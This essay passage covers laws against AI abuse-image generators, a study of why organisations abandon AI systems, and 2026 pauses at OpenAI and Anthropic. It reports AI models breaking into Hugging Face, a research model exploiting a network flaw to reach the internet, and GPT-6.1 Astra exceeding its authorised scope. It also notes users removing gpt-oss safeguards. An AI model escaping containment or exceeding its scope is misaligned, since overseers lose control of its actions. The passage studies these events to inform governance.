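Lawmakers have been willing to ban AI tools themselves in one narrow area, the generation of child sexual abuse images. In February 2025 the British government proposed, in its Crime and Policing Bill, to make it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI tool designed to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence would also cover tools adapted for this purpose, so it would apply to a person who fine-tuned an ordinary image generator to produce these images, even if that person never shared the result.

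The EU has amended its AI Act to deal with the same problem. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and its bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December. The Act's bans generally forbid selling, putting into service or using a system. Britain's proposal would apply at an earlier stage, by making it a crime to make or possess the tool.

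These measures are close to the rule that some models should not exist, but they apply it to the easiest case. A tool built to generate abuse images has no legitimate use that could outweigh the harm, so nobody has to estimate its benefits. Britain's proposal also depends on the tool's purpose, so an ordinary image generator would not become illegal just because someone could misuse it.

A similar law could cover a drug-discovery model that someone had deliberately altered to design chemical weapons. It would do little about a model like EVEScape, whose useful predictions are also the dangerous ones. Lawmakers would still have to weigh the benefits of such a model against its risks.

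### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Organisations do abandon AI projects, though often for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic misuse. For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and grouped the reasons they found into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from people affected or involved, technical problems during development, organisational dynamics, limited resources, and legal concerns. They then looked for real cases in two places.

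One was a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of 2,109 entries, they identified 91, or about 4%, in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. About half of those 81 involved discrimination, and about half involved privacy or security. Feedback, such as public criticism, contributed to roughly half of the 91, and legal concerns to about four in ten. (The study's text and table give slightly different counts for some of these categories.)

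The other source was a survey of people who work on AI systems. In 28 usable responses, Chappidi and Singh found 12 systems that organisations had abandoned and 5 that respondents thought should have been abandoned but were not. Ethical concerns appeared in only 3 of these 17 cases, all among the abandoned systems. Technical problems appeared in 14, and limited resources and organisational dynamics in 9 each.

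| | Incident database | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91 | 17, of which 12 were abandoned |
| Ethical concerns contributed | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Typical timing | 85% after deployment | Mostly before deployment |

The difference comes largely from where the cases were found. People add a system to an incident database because it has caused harm or controversy, so ethical objections are bound to be common there. The survey covers more projects that failed quietly, but it is small, and its respondents volunteered through professional networks. Neither sample gives a reliable estimate of how often ethical concerns stop AI projects.

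The study is more useful for showing how these decisions happen. Most survey respondents said their organisation had no specific process for deciding whether to abandon a system. Cost can also decide the matter when there are ethical objections. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, of spreading misinformation, but a university spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it in a public statement about its withdrawal. This suggests that requiring developers to pay for hosting, vetting and security in advance might let funders stop some risky projects that an ethical argument would not.

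An abandoned system may also return. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from the database because the organisation had only suspended the system, moved it elsewhere or changed a feature and reintroduced it. Many survey respondents expected their organisation to try again, for instance when staff had more time.

The study provides much less evidence about models that could enable mass harm. Chappidi and Singh list misuse by malicious actors as one of ten ethical concerns. The survey cases include chatbots, fraud detection and document summaries, but no system for designing pathogens or attacking computers.

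### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's promise to halt was first seriously tested in the summer of 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company had stopped by 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models improve by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI ran smaller tests. The company had also imposed its strictest security requirements on all work with Astra. Some training and testing met these requirements and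 continued, but a significant amount remained paused until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

OpenAI therefore stopped individual pieces of work on Astra but not development as a whole. Whether it kept its promise depends on whether its new security requirements count as the safeguards the framework requires. If they do, OpenAI could properly continue any work that met them. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do, because the framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but does not specify those for Critical ones.

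OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When OpenAI gave Astra that rating on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. The update was an expectation rather than a firm commitment, but OpenAI lacked detailed rules for the most dangerous models when it first needed them.

OpenAI stopped work again after 20 September, halting training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A research model in training had exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

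OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The worry was what the model might do by itself rather than what a customer might ask it to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

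Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks to strengthen its security. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said that safety incidents had not prompted the decision. This is the only one of these cases in which a company delayed the start of training. It also shows that Anthropic will sometimes delay training even though it no longer promises to pause.

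OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model gpt-oss is a clearer example of concern about misuse. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained versions of the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing, concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, and published it. Users have since made hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed.

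| Case | What stopped | For how long | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Release | A short delay, then release | Misuse of altered copies |
| OpenAI's latest models, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Containing, monitoring and aligning models |
| Astra, August 2026 | Work that did not meet new security requirements | Until each piece of work met them | Security around a model that might have Critical hacking abilities |
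| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Training and testing | 11 days | A model that got around network restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | Still held back in mid-November | The model's own conduct |
| Anthropic's new models, 2026 | Start of training | Six weeks | Security |

The concerns in the table overlap somewhat. Better security can keep a model from being stolen as well as from escaping, and Critical hacking ability would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal. But OpenAI's account of its August pause is mainly about keeping its own models under control.

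### The cost of stopping alone

OpenAI said the security work caused great cost and delay to its research. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to InfoCom, the company has also complained that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

OpenAI has tried to make such decisions more routine. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. These reviews give the company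 regular opportunities to stop, but they are internal, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions.

A shared standard could reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed threshold of ability. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that they left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

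Perplexity alone would be a poor guide to misuse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold, like a limit on computing power, might help companies coordinate on the largest general-purpose models but would miss specialised biological ones.

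### No documented refusal over misuse

In these cases, the companies delayed training, paused it or withheld the trained model, mostly because they doubted that they could control it. None of these cases, and none of the abandoned systems that Chappidi and Singh discuss individually, involved refusing to train a model because people might misuse it. There is therefore no documented example here of the strictest option in the rule proposed by Hanke and colleagues.

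The lack of documented refusals is weak evidence that nobody has ever refused to build a model. Chappidi and Singh point out that organisations seldom document projects they drop early, and a laboratory that decides against a dangerous model has good reason not to publicise the idea. A scientist may have abandoned such a project after a conversation with a colleague, leaving no record.

Developers have more visibly chosen to build a model without some dangerous abilities than to give up the model entirely. Evo 2's developers left some viral data out of its training data, and Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to help with cyberattacks. Developers lose much less this way, which may be why it happens more often.
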